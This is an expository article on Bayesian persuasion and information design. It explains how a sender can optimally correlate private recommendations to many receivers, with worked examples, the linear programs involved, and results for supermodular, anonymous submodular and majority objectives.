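# Computing the best way for one sender to inform many receivers: the solved cases and the general problem

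## The problem: one sender, many receivers and a message for each

Bayesian persuasion is a part of game theory that studies influence through information alone. One party, the *sender*, will learn a fact that matters to other people, the *receivers*, who have to act without seeing it. She cannot pay or force them, but she controls how much they find out. She may blur the truth on purpose, provided that the receivers know in advance how she blurs it. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes's rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, which the theory assumes every receiver applies correctly. Economists also call the subject information design, and computer scientists call it signaling. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) reviews applications to school grades, bank stress tests, police patrols and traffic routing.

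Finding the sender's best policy takes little computation for a single receiver with a handful of options. It takes much more when there are many receivers and the sender can tell each of them something different, because she then has to plan which receivers hear good news together, as well as how often each one hears it. Since 2016 researchers have found fast exact algorithms for some of these problems and good approximations for others. For a few, they have proved that no fast algorithm can find even a rough approximation, under standard assumptions.

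### One receiver

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the standard model with the example of a prosecutor (the sender) and a judge (the receiver). The defendant is either guilty or innocent. This fact is the *state*, which the judge cannot see. The prosecutor and the judge share a *prior* probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both mistakes equally bad, so he convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless. She chooses an investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask an expert), and the law requires her to report its full outcome.

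An investigation is an example of a *signaling scheme*: a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each message the receiver may get. The sender picks a scheme, and the receiver sees which one. Chance then determines the state, the scheme produces a message, and the receiver acts. The sender cannot change the scheme once she knows the state. This is the *commitment* assumption.

If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If it always uncovers the truth, he convicts 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can do better with a test that always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant and returns "guilty" for an innocent one with probability 3/7. The test then returns "guilty" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of these results come from guilty defendants, so a "guilty" result leaves the judge believing the defendant is guilty with probability exactly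 0.5. He is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and because the model breaks ties in the sender's favor, he convicts 60 percent of the time. He does so even though he knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

No investigation can make the judge convict more than 60 percent of the time. A rational judge's belief in guilt, averaged over all the messages he might receive, must equal the prior of 0.3. He convicts only at beliefs of 0.5 or more, so if he convicted more than 60 percent of the time, the average would be above 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging condition is the only constraint, so every distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior comes from some scheme.

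The sender can use any messages, such as lab reports or colored cards, but she loses nothing by using messages that simply name an action. Suppose a scheme has forty possible messages, and the judge convicts after twenty-five of them. She can replace those twenty-five with the single message "convict" and the other fifteen with "acquit". The judge's belief after "convict" is then a weighted average of the twenty-five earlier beliefs. Convicting was the better choice at each of them, and since expected payoffs are linear in the belief, it is also the better choice at their average. He acts as before in every state, so the sender's payoff stays the same. She can therefore limit herself to schemes that are *direct*, meaning that each message recommends an action, and *persuasive*, meaning that the receiver does best to follow the recommendation. In the 2017 survey *Algorithmic Information Structure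 Design*, Dughmi writes the sender's problem over these schemes as a small linear program (maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints), with one variable for each pair of a state and an action.

### The commitment assumption

Everything above depends on the prosecutor keeping to a 3/7 probability of a "guilty" result when the defendant is innocent. Once she knows that a defendant is innocent, she would rather make that result certain. If the judge expects her to do so, he learns nothing from a "guilty" result and acquits everyone. Economists call talk without commitment *cheap talk*.

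Outside rules commit some senders. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 Supreme Court ruling that obliges prosecutors to hand over evidence favorable to the accused, and to clinical trials, which researchers must register before they enroll patients. Dughmi adds that the operator of an automated scheme can publish its source code, and that users can audit its messages statistically over time. The general-purpose defense of assuming commitment, which Dughmi and Xu (2016) single out in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, is that a sender who deals with receivers repeatedly over a long horizon has a reputation to lose. Commitment in the model stands in for the credibility she builds.

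This defense is weaker than it looks, because the best scheme is random. Receivers may be able to check each past message against the truth, but the scheme itself calls an innocent man "guilty" three times in seven, so no single case proves a breach. Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, studies a repeated version of the prosecutor's problem, in which the sender faces a new receiver each period and every receiver sees the whole record. If the receivers know how much the sender minds lying, her average payoff cannot exceed the prior probability of the good state, however patient she is. Whenever some message would win the receiver over, the low prior guarantees that in the bad state she also sends, at least sometimes, another message that fails to do so. Since she is willing to send that losing message, she would do just as well in the long run by sending it every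 time in the bad state. But then she would win only in the good state. The prosecutor therefore wins at most 30 percent of cases instead of 60, which is no more than she would win by being honest.

Best and Quigley (2017) state in *Persuasion for the Long Run* that a patient sender matches the average payoff of a committed one if and only if the receivers monitor her perfectly and her best scheme is *partitional*, meaning that a given state always yields the same message. Kamenica notes that a sender loses nothing by avoiding randomness when there is a continuum of states and the receiver has finitely many actions. Matching the committed sender's payoff is therefore hardest when there are few states, as in the problems that the algorithms take as input.

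The 2024 version, *Persuasion for the long run*, shows that a public record of coarse summary statistics, like the ratings on many websites, can restore the persuasion payoff without loss. Pei finds that the sender can also come close to the commitment payoff if the receivers do not know her cost of lying and it might be nearly as large as her gain from a lie.

Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, use a model without repetition. The sender runs experiments in private and shows the receiver only the results she likes. She cannot forge results, and the receiver does not know how many experiments she was able to run. If she can always run at least one and her preferences do not depend on the state, some equilibrium gives her the full commitment payoff. Because the receiver allows for the cherry-picking, favorable results must be stronger than they would otherwise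 need to be. In their example, he requires a belief of 0.75 before he adopts a product. If the sender has an even chance of being stopped after each experiment, she must design a test whose positive result, taken at face value, would justify a belief of 0.83.

These results all concern a single receiver, so they offer some reassurance about the many-receiver case but do not settle it. For a single receiver, Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender's payoff with commitment is at least as high as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior. The optimum computed under commitment is therefore an upper bound on the sender's payoff even where commitment is doubtful.

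### Many receivers

Kamenica and Gentzkow also briefly considered the case of several receivers. If each one cares only about his own action, and the sender's utility is a sum of separate terms, one per receiver, she can solve each receiver's problem on its own. If all of them must see the same message, they share one belief and the one-receiver method still works in principle. They saw no easy extension to receivers who care about one another's actions and get separate messages.

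*Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko 2019), which had circulated since 2016, studies an intermediate case. Each receiver can either *adopt*, which the sender wants, or *decline*. His payoff depends only on his own action and the state, so there are no *externalities* among receivers. The sender's utility, however, is a function $f(S)$ of the whole set $S$ of receivers who adopt. This function need not be a sum of separate terms for each receiver, so the sender's utility can link their decisions even though their own payoffs do not.

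Recommendations still suffice here, because the merging argument works for each receiver in turn. Dughmi and Xu point out that persuasiveness even becomes stronger than usual: since nobody's payoff depends on anybody else, each receiver does best to follow his recommendation whether or not the others follow theirs. (When receivers do affect one another, as Kamenica warns, recommendations are enough only if the players settle on the equilibrium the sender likes best.)

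With several receivers, the sender may be able to use a *private* scheme, in which each receiver sees only his own message and the sender can correlate the messages, or a *public* scheme, in which everyone sees the same message. Dughmi shows how much the difference can matter with the example of an academic adviser whose student has applied for two fellowships. The student is excellent with probability 1/3 and weak otherwise. Each fellowship program gains 1 from funding an excellent student and loses 1 from funding a weak one, and the adviser wants at least one program to fund the student. With a public letter, her best scheme recommends an award whenever the student is excellent and half the time when the student is weak. Both programs then fund the student with probability 2/3, and otherwise neither does.

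With private letters, she can flip a coin whenever the student is weak and recommend the award to only the program the coin picks. Each program still always gets a favorable letter for an excellent student and gets one half the time for a weak student, so it has the same reason to comply as before. Every weak student now gets exactly one award, so the adviser always achieves her goal of at least one. If she needed both awards, the public letter would be optimal and the coin flip would be a mistake. The two schemes would be equally good if she cared about the expected number of awards, which is 4/3 under either.

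### Three receivers

A slightly larger example will help compare the methods. A product is good with probability 1/3 and bad with probability 2/3. Receivers 1, 2 and 3 gain 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 from adopting a good product, and each loses 1 from adopting a bad one. Declining is worth 0. Without any information, all three decline, because even receiver 1 expects 1/3 × 1.2 − 2/3 × 1 = −0.27 from adopting.

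Now let the sender advise receiver 1 alone. In the good state she has no reason to hold back, so she always tells him to adopt. In the bad state she tells him to adopt with some probability $q$. His expected gain from following that advice is proportional to

$$\tfrac13 \times 1.2 \;-\; \tfrac23 \times q \times 1 \;=\; 0.4 - \tfrac23 q ,$$

which is nonnegative as long as $q$ is at most 0.6. This largest value is his *persuasion level*, $a_1$. The term comes from Babichenko and Barman (2017), in *Algorithmic Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion*, who describe it as the greatest probability with which the sender can "lie" to a receiver. It equals the prior odds of the good state times the ratio of his gain to his loss, and never exceeds 1. Receiver 1 therefore adopts with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.733, against 1/3 if he always learned the truth. The same sum for the other two gives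 levels of 0.4 and 0.2.

| Receiver | Gain if good | Loss if bad | Expected gain with no information | Persuasion level | Highest probability of adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 | −0.27 | 0.6 | 0.733 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.4 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.53 | 0.2 | 0.467 |

The levels limit each receiver separately but do not restrict the joint pattern. In the bad state the sender may tell receiver 1 to adopt on 60 percent of occasions, receiver 2 on 40 percent and receiver 3 on 20 percent. She can nest these occasions, spread them out so that they rarely overlap, or draw them independently. No receiver can tell from his own messages which pattern she uses, but the choice matters a great deal to her, and the pattern she prefers depends on $f$.

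### What the sender may want

Almost all of the theory assumes that $f$ is *monotone*, so that an extra adopter never hurts. Beyond that, what counts is how the value of one more adopter changes as the group grows. The objective is *submodular* if a further adopter is worth less, or at least no more, when there are already more of them. In symbols, for any sets $S \subseteq T$ and any receiver $i$ outside $T$,

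$$f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\;\ge\; f(T\cup\{i\})-f(T).$$

If the inequality is always reversed, $f$ is *supermodular*. If it is always an equality, $f$ is *additive*, and hence both submodular and supermodular. An additive $f$ is, up to a constant, a sum of values, one for each adopter. An *anonymous* objective depends only on how many receivers adopt.

Four everyday aims show how these classes differ.

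| Aim | Everyday case | Value with 0, 1, 2, 3 adopters | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adopter | A founder who needs one investor | 0, 1, 1, 1 | Submodular and anonymous |
| A majority | A lobbyist who needs most of a committee | 0, 0, 1, 1 | Anonymous only |
| Unanimity | A developer who needs every owner on a plot to sell | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Supermodular and anonymous |
| Sum of sales | A shop that earns 1 on each sale | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Additive and anonymous |

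The majority objective fits neither of the two main classes. The second adopter is worth 1 and the first and third are worth nothing, so the value of an additional adopter rises and then falls. The lobbyist comes from Babichenko and Barman, who also give examples of objectives that belong to only one class. If a marketer tries to win over opinion leaders whose followers overlap, her objective is submodular because each additional leader brings in fewer new people, but it is not anonymous because it depends on which leaders she has won. A shop with different profit margins on different customers has an additive objective that is not anonymous.

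### Why computation is the difficulty

Dughmi and Xu write the sender's problem as a linear program. Let $\lambda(\theta)$ be the prior probability of state $\theta$, and let $u_i(\theta)$ be what receiver $i$ gains from adopting instead of declining in that state. The unknowns are the probabilities $\varphi(\theta,S)$ that the sender, in state $\theta$, tells exactly the receivers in $S$ to adopt.

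$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_{\theta}\lambda(\theta)\sum_{S}\varphi(\theta,S)\,f(S)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{\theta}\lambda(\theta)\,u_i(\theta)\sum_{S\ni i}\varphi(\theta,S)\;\ge\;0 \quad\text{for every receiver } i,\\
& \sum_{S}\varphi(\theta,S)=1 \quad\text{for every state } \theta,\\
& \varphi(\theta,S)\ge 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint is persuasiveness for the advice to adopt. The program leaves out the matching constraint for the advice to decline, because a monotone objective makes it unnecessary: if a receiver would rather adopt even when she tells him to decline, the sender can tell him to adopt every time and lose nothing. (The sender's utility may also depend on the state, in which case $f$ carries a subscript $\theta$ and nothing else changes.)

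For the three receivers above there are 8 sets and 2 states, hence 16 variables, and a spreadsheet is enough to solve the program. Each new receiver doubles the number of sets. With 30 receivers there are 1,073,741,824 sets and twice as many variables. With 300 receivers, the number of sets has 91 digits. Yet the program for 30 receivers has only 32 constraints apart from the nonnegativity conditions. By a standard fact about linear programs, some optimal solution therefore has at most 32 nonzero variables. So a short optimal scheme always exists, and the hard part is finding which few of the billion sets it uses.

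Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. Solving the program by listing every set is not fast in this sense, because the work doubles with each added receiver. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP. A proof that a problem is NP-hard is therefore much stronger evidence against a fast algorithm than the fact that nobody has found one, which leaves the problem open.

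When the exact optimum is too hard to compute, an algorithm may still guarantee a fraction of it. An algorithm has an *approximation ratio* of 0.6 if it achieves at least 60 percent of the best possible payoff on every instance. A *polynomial-time approximation scheme* (PTAS) comes within any error ε chosen in advance, though its running time may grow very steeply as ε shrinks. A *fully polynomial-time approximation scheme* (FPTAS) has a running time that also grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

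How the algorithm gets access to the sender's objective $f$ also matters. A complete table of $f$ would have one entry for every set, so reading it would take exponential time in the number of receivers. Researchers therefore assume access to a subroutine, called an *oracle*. A *value oracle* returns $f(S)$ for any given set $S$. A *demand oracle* solves a harder problem. Given a price for each receiver, it returns the set that maximizes $f(S)$ minus the prices of its members. For the founder who needs one investor, with prices of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, the answer is receiver 2 alone, for a net value of 0.8. A value oracle can always replace a demand oracle if the algorithm tries every set, but for 30 receivers that again takes about a billion queries.

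## 2016: exact solutions with two states of the world

With two states, one good and one bad, most of the choices in this linear program are easy. Arieli and Babichenko identified the remaining problem and solved it exactly for three kinds of objective: supermodular, anonymous submodular, and supermajority, where the sender succeeds once enough receivers adopt. Babichenko and Barman then found a polynomial-time algorithm for every anonymous objective.

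### What the sender has left to choose

Let $\gamma$ be the prior probability of the good state, and suppose each receiver wants to adopt in the good state and decline in the bad one. Take any persuasive scheme and change it so that the sender tells everyone to adopt in the good state. Hearing "adopt" is now stronger evidence of the good state, so each receiver still complies. Since $f$ is monotone, the sender does at least as well as before. She can therefore recommend adoption to everyone in the good state, which leaves only her recommendations in the bad state to choose.

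There she can tell receiver $i$ to adopt with any probability up to his persuasion level $a_i$. A receiver who hears "decline" learns that the state is bad, so he complies too. The sender's best payoff is then

$$V=\gamma f(N)+(1-\gamma)f^+(a),$$

where $N$ is the set of all receivers and

$$f^+(a)=\max_{\mu}\ \sum_{S}\mu(S)f(S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{S\ni i}\mu(S)\le a_i \text{ for every } i,\quad \sum_S\mu(S)=1,\quad \mu\ge 0 .$$

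Here $\mu(S)$ is the probability that, in the bad state, exactly the receivers in $S$ hear "adopt". Babichenko and Barman recognized $f^+$ as the *concave closure* of $f$, a tool already used in discrete optimization. Each set of receivers corresponds to a corner of an $n$-dimensional cube, where coordinate $i$ is 1 if receiver $i$ is in the set and 0 otherwise. Suppose a pole of height $f(S)$ stands on each corner. The concave closure is the lowest concave roof that lies on or above all the poles. Its height above the point $a$ is the largest weighted average of pole heights, over all weightings of the corners that average to $a$. With two receivers and a sender who needs both to adopt, that height is the smaller of $a_1$ and $a_2$. If she needs only one to adopt, it is $a_1+a_2$, capped at 1.

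None of the constraints links one receiver to another. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2023) proves that within each state, the sender can correlate the receivers' beliefs however she likes, provided that she could induce each receiver's own beliefs if he were the only one. A receiver's belief depends only on how often he gets each message in each state, so the sender can keep those frequencies fixed and change which messages go out together without changing anybody's belief. When the two states are taken together, however, rational receivers who share a prior cannot hold just any combination of beliefs. Suppose the states are equally likely and two receivers each get a message that matches the state 90 percent of the time. They can disagree at most 20 percent of the time, since one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. With richer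 messages, the restrictions on joint beliefs become very complicated.

Computing $V$ and computing $f^+$ are equally hard. An algorithm that finds 80 percent of $f^+(a)$ also achieves at least 80 percent of $V$, because the sender gets the term $\gamma f(N)$ in full. Conversely, Babichenko and Barman note that any list of numbers between 0 and 1 is the list of persuasion levels of some instance. In instances where the good state is rare, $\gamma f(N)$ contributes little to $V$, so approximating $V$ amounts to approximating $f^+$.

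The assumption about the receivers' preferences loses no generality, since Arieli and Babichenko show how to convert any other instance into one that satisfies it. If the sender's utility depends on the state, $f^+$ is the closure of her objective for the bad state.

The reduced problem is still large, because it has one unknown $\mu(S)$ for every set of receivers. But the levels are now fixed, and the sender only has to decide how to correlate the recommendations.

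### Supermodular objectives: nested recommendations

The receivers are numbered so that $a_1\ge a_2\ge\dots\ge a_n$, with $a_{n+1}=0$. In the bad state, the sender draws one number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and tells receiver $i$ to adopt if the number is at most $a_i$. Each receiver then hears "adopt" as often as his level allows, and whenever he hears it, so does everyone who is easier to persuade. The set of receivers who hear "adopt" is $\{1,\dots,k\}$ with probability $a_k-a_{k+1}$ and empty with probability $1-a_1$.

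This scheme is optimal for every supermodular objective. To prove it, let $d_k=f(\{1,\dots,k\})-f(\{1,\dots,k-1\})$ be the value that receiver $k$ adds when all the easier receivers have already adopted. Now take any set $S$ and build it up by adding its members in numerical order. When receiver $k$ joins, the members already present are some or all of $\{1,\dots,k-1\}$. Under supermodularity he adds no more to a smaller group than to a larger one, so he adds at most $d_k$. Therefore

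$$f(S)\;\le\; f(\emptyset)+\sum_{k\in S} d_k .$$

Now average both sides over any scheme the sender might use in the bad state. Receiver $k$ appears in the random set with probability at most $a_k$, and $d_k$ is never negative, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,f(S)\;\le\; f(\emptyset)+\sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k d_k .$$

The nested scheme reaches this bound. Its sets have the form $\{1,\dots,j\}$, so each receiver $k$ in a set joins all the easier receivers and adds exactly $d_k$. Each receiver $k$ appears with probability exactly $a_k$.

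The formula needs only $n+1$ values of $f$, so a value oracle is enough. The sender can choose the scheme before she knows her exact objective, as long as she is sure it is supermodular.

*Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) contains an example with one seller and three buyers. The seller earns 1 on each sale, and producing $k$ items costs her $0.5\sqrt{k}$. Each extra item costs less than the last, so her profit (0.50, 1.29 or 2.13 for one, two or three sales) is supermodular. The buyers' levels are 1, 0.5 and 0.001. In the bad state she recommends the product to the first buyer alone with probability 0.5, to the first two with probability 0.499 and to all three with probability 0.001, for an expected profit of about 0.90.

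For the developer who needs every owner to sell, the formula reduces to the lowest level. In the three-receiver example, where the levels are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, all three adopt in the bad state with probability 0.2. Over both states, the developer succeeds with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.467. No scheme can do better, because receiver 3 never adopts more often than that, even when he is the only one to persuade.

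### Anonymous submodular objectives: recommendations spread out

Now suppose the objective is anonymous and submodular, like that of the founder who needs one investor, and write it as $f(S)=g(|S|)$. The nested scheme is a poor choice for the founder because she wants to avoid occasions when many investors say yes and occasions when none do.

Plot $g$ at the whole numbers and join the points with straight lines. The resulting curve $\hat g$ is concave. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. The expected number of adopters in the bad state is at most $s=a_1+\dots+a_n$, so for any scheme

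$$\mathbb{E}\,g(|S|)\;\le\;\hat g\big(\mathbb{E}|S|\big)\;\le\;\hat g(s).$$

The function $\hat g$ is linear between neighboring whole numbers, so Jensen's inequality holds with equality there. The sender therefore reaches the bound if the number of adopters is always one of the two whole numbers around $s$ and averages $s$.

It remains to show that some scheme can keep the number that steady while giving each receiver his own probability $a_i$. Let $m$ be the whole part of $s$, and take the slice of the cube where the coordinates add up to between $m$ and $m+1$. The point $a$ lies in this slice, and every point of the slice is a weighted average of its corners. At a corner, $n$ independent boundary conditions hold with equality. The sum of the coordinates cannot equal both $m$ and $m+1$, so at least $n-1$ of these conditions fix a coordinate at 0 or 1. The remaining coordinate is then also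 0 or 1, because either a condition fixes it or the sum is a whole number. Each corner therefore corresponds to a set of $m$ or $m+1$ receivers, and the sender can use the weights that average the corners to $a$ as the probabilities of choosing each set.

She can also find the sets by hand. She lays the levels end to end on a line, in any order, as segments of length $a_i$. She then draws a random number $U$ between 0 and 1, marks the points $U$, $U+1$, $U+2$ and so on up to the end of the line, and tells each receiver to adopt if a mark falls in his segment. No segment is longer than 1, so none gets two marks, and segment $i$ gets one with probability $a_i$. The number of marks is always $m$ or $m+1$.

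In the example, the levels add up to 1.2. Laying them out in the order 1, 3, 2 gives $\{1,2\}$ with probability 0.2, $\{1\}$ with 0.4, $\{2\}$ with 0.2 and $\{3\}$ with 0.2. At least one receiver always adopts, so the founder always finds an investor, even though no receiver has a level above 0.6. Again, the same scheme works for every objective in the class.

The argument requires the sender's objective to be anonymous as well as submodular. If the sender cares which receivers adopt, the slice still provides sets of the right size, but they may contain the wrong receivers. For submodular objectives in general, the exact problem is NP-hard.

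### Majorities

The lobbyist, who needs at least $k$ adopters, cannot rely on either scheme. In the example, with $k=2$, the nested scheme wins a majority in the bad state with probability 0.4 and the founder's scheme with probability 0.2. The nested scheme sometimes recommends adoption to three receivers when two would be enough, and the founder's scheme often recommends it to only one, which gains the lobbyist nothing. She does best by recommending adoption to exactly two receivers at a time.

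In general, she needs the largest total probability $\beta_k$ that her scheme can place on sets of exactly $k$ receivers. The answer is a lemma of Arieli and Babichenko, which Babichenko and Barman restate:

$$\beta_k(a_1,\dots,a_n)=\min_{0\le m\le k-1}\ \frac{a_{m+1}+\dots+a_n}{k-m}.$$

The formula is an upper bound because, for any $m < k$, every set of $k$ receivers contains at least $k-m$ receivers outside the $m$ with the highest levels. The expected number of receivers outside those $m$ who hear "adopt" is at most $a_{m+1}+\dots+a_n$, so the total probability of the $k$-sets is at most that sum divided by $k-m$.

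The sender can reach the bound using the construction with marks on a line. Let $\beta=\min(\beta_k,1)$. She first cuts every level above $\beta$ down to $\beta$. The levels still add up to at least $k\beta$. If she cut $k$ or more levels, those alone add up to at least $k\beta$. If she cut only $m<k$, they contribute $m\beta$, and the formula guarantees at least $(k-m)\beta$ from the rest. She then trims the levels until they add up to exactly $k\beta$, lays them end to end as segments, and draws a random point $U$ in the first stretch of length $\beta$. The marks $U, U+\beta, \dots, U+(k-1)\beta$ fall in $k$ different segments, because no segment is longer than $\beta$. With probability $\beta$, she recommends adoption to the $k$ receivers whose segments contain marks, and otherwise she recommends it to nobody.

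For the three receivers and $k=2$, the two candidates in the minimum, (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2)/2 and (0.4 + 0.2)/1, both equal 0.6. The marks give $\{1,2\}$ with probability 0.4 and $\{1,3\}$ with probability 0.2, so receiver 1 hears "adopt" every time the lobbyist makes an attempt.

The two candidates can also be far apart. If the levels were 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the first would be 0.55 and the second 0.2. Receiver 1 is available 90 percent of the time, but every majority needs at least one of the other two, and at least one of them is available at most 20 percent of the time.

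Each of the three goals requires a different correlation among the recommendations, as the next table shows for the bad state. The last row gives the result of drawing each recommendation independently.

| Scheme | Sets that hear "adopt" | All three adopt | At least two | At least one | Expected adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | {1,2,3} 0.2, {1,2} 0.2, {1} 0.2 | **0.2** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
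| Pairs | {1,2} 0.4, {1,3} 0.2 | 0 | **0.6** | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Spread out | {1,2} 0.2, {1} 0.4, {2} 0.2, {3} 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | **1** | 1.2 |
| Independent | All eight sets | 0.048 | 0.344 | 0.808 | 1.2 |

A shop that earns 1 on each sale would be indifferent among the four schemes. For the other senders the choice matters, and no single scheme is optimal for two of them. For example, to reach unanimity with probability 0.2 in the bad state, the sender has to use up receiver 3's level on sets of three, and then she cannot win a majority in that state more than 40 percent of the time. Everyone adopts in the good state, so the overall success rates of the best schemes are 0.467 for unanimity, 0.733 for a majority and 1 for at least one adopter.

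Correlating recommendations can help the sender considerably in large groups. Suppose a lobbyist needs 51 votes from a committee of 101 members, each with a level of 0.4. If everyone hears the same message, she wins 40 percent of the time in the bad state. If she instead privately recommends a yes vote to exactly 51 members, chosen at random, she can win with probability 101 × 0.4/51, or about 79 percent, in that state.

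### Any objective that counts adopters

Some anonymous objectives reward several group sizes at once, and the sender then has to divide each receiver's level among the sizes. Babichenko and Barman find the best division with a linear program. Let $\alpha_k$ be the probability that exactly $k$ receivers hear "adopt" in the bad state, and let $a_i^k$ be the part of receiver $i$'s level that the sender spends on sets of size $k$. If $g(0)=0$, the program is

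$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \alpha_1g(1)+\dots+\alpha_ng(n)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & 0\le\alpha_k\le\beta_k(a_1^k,\dots,a_n^k)\quad\text{for every size } k,\\
& a_i^1+\dots+a_i^n\le a_i\quad\text{for every receiver } i,\\
& \alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_n\le 1 .
\end{aligned}
$$

Since $\beta_k$ is the minimum of $k$ expressions, the first condition can be written as $k$ linear inequalities. These are valid only if the parts are in descending order, $a_1^k\ge\dots\ge a_n^k$, because the formula for $\beta_k$ assumes this order. Babichenko and Barman prove that some optimal scheme keeps this order at every size, so they can add the ordering as a constraint. For 30 receivers, the resulting program has 930 variables, compared with about a billion in the original.

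To prove the ordering result, they take the size probabilities $\alpha_k$ of any feasible scheme and rebuild the scheme from the largest sets down. At each size they include the receivers with the most left of their level, using tied receivers equally. This uses the hard-to-persuade receivers as little as possible, so it fails only if every other scheme with the same size probabilities would also fail.

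The preprint of *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko and Barman, 2016) lets $m$ run up to $k$ in the formula for $\beta_k$, which causes a division by zero. The version published in 2017 fixes this by stopping before $k$. Both versions also require the $\alpha_k$ to add up to exactly 1 over the sizes from 1 to $n$, which leaves out the option of recommending adoption to nobody. Unanimity in the three-receiver example would then come out at 0.1 instead of 0.2, because the sender would have to use some of her persuasion to ensure that there is always at least one adopter. Requiring the sum to be at most 1 fixes this.

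The counting step in their proof also leads to a much smaller program. If the rebuilding gets stuck, then for some $m$ the inequality

$$\sum_{k>m}(k-m)\,\alpha_k\;\le\;a_{m+1}+\dots+a_n$$

must fail. Every real scheme satisfies this inequality for all $m$ from 0 to $n-1$, since a set of size $k$ contains at least $k-m$ receivers other than the first $m$. So these $n$ inequalities, together with $\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_n\le1$, describe exactly which size probabilities are possible. A spreadsheet can maximize $\sum_k\alpha_kg(k)$ under them even for 300 receivers, and the rebuilding procedure then finds the sets.

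For an example that fits none of the earlier classes, suppose that the founder's company is worth 1 if one or two investors join, and 3 if all three do. With levels of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the inequalities are

$$\alpha_1+2\alpha_2+3\alpha_3\le1.2,\qquad \alpha_2+2\alpha_3\le0.6,\qquad \alpha_3\le0.2,\qquad \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3\le 1.$$

The best choice is $\alpha_1=0.6$, $\alpha_2=0$ and $\alpha_3=0.2$, so the founder never targets exactly two investors. She can implement it by targeting $\{1,2,3\}$ with probability 0.2, $\{1\}$ with probability 0.4 and $\{2\}$ with probability 0.2. In the bad state this is worth 1.2 to her, compared with 1.0 for each of the nested and spread-out schemes and 0.6 for the lobbyist's pairs.

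The program has a simple solution when all receivers have the same level $a$. Arieli and Babichenko (2022), in *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs*, plot the sender's utility when the fraction of adopters is $0, 1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$, and take the lowest concave curve that lies on or above these points. Its height at $a$ is the sender's best payoff in the bad state. To achieve it, she draws a group size at random with mean $na$, then picks a group of that size uniformly at random. Kamenica and Gentzkow's solution for one receiver uses a similar concave curve over the receiver's beliefs instead of the fraction of adopters.

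For unequal receivers, a clean formula exists when the utility is concave in this fraction, convex in it (through the nested scheme), or a threshold function of it (through $\beta_k$). The two write that one exists only in the concave case, but their own earlier work also covers the other two. For other shapes the sender needs to solve a linear program.

### More states, and when simpler schemes are enough

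The journal version of Arieli and Babichenko's paper, published in 2019, extends the results for supermodular and anonymous submodular objectives to more than two states. It also extends the supermodular result to receivers who affect one another's payoffs. The arguments about correlation carry over because they concern one state at a time. Given the probability with which each receiver hears "adopt" in a state, nested sets are still best for supermodular objectives, and sets of two neighboring sizes are still best for anonymous submodular ones. But these probabilities are no longer fixed in advance. A receiver may tolerate more bad recommendations in a mildly bad state than in a terrible one, so the sender has to decide how to divide each receiver's tolerance among the states.

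Arieli and colleagues describe the general problem in the same two steps. First, the sender chooses how often each receiver will hold each belief, as if that receiver were alone. Then, for each state, she finds the best way to correlate the receivers' beliefs. The second step is an instance of optimal transport, a mathematical problem that originally concerned the cheapest way to move goods from producers to consumers.

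Their framework also covers receivers who do more than adopt or decline. In one example, a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and two workers each put in effort equal to the probability they assign to its being good. The manager wants the higher of the two efforts to be as large as possible when the project is bad. If she reveals nothing, both efforts are 1/2. She does better by encouraging both workers when the project is good. When it is bad, she flips a coin to choose one worker to tell the truth and encourages the other. An encouraged worker then believes that the project is good with probability 2/3, so at least one worker always puts in effort 2/3.

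The 2019 paper also gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which the sender loses nothing by using a public scheme, or a *conditionally independent* one, which draws the receivers' recommendations separately once the state is known. According to Arieli and Babichenko, the condition for public schemes comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups divide what they earn together. The link is easy to derive when all receivers have the same level $a$, strictly between 0 and 1. After a public message either all of them adopt or none does, so the best public scheme earns $a f(N)$ in the bad state, taking $f(\emptyset)=0$. Suppose one can divide $f(N)$ into shares, one per receiver, so that the shares of every group $S$ add up to at least $f(S)$, which is called a *core* allocation. For any private scheme, if $S$ is the set of adopters, the expected value of $f(S)$ is at most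 the expected total of their shares, which is at most $a f(N)$, so private messages gain nothing. If no such division exists, a standard theorem about the core implies that some private scheme does strictly better.

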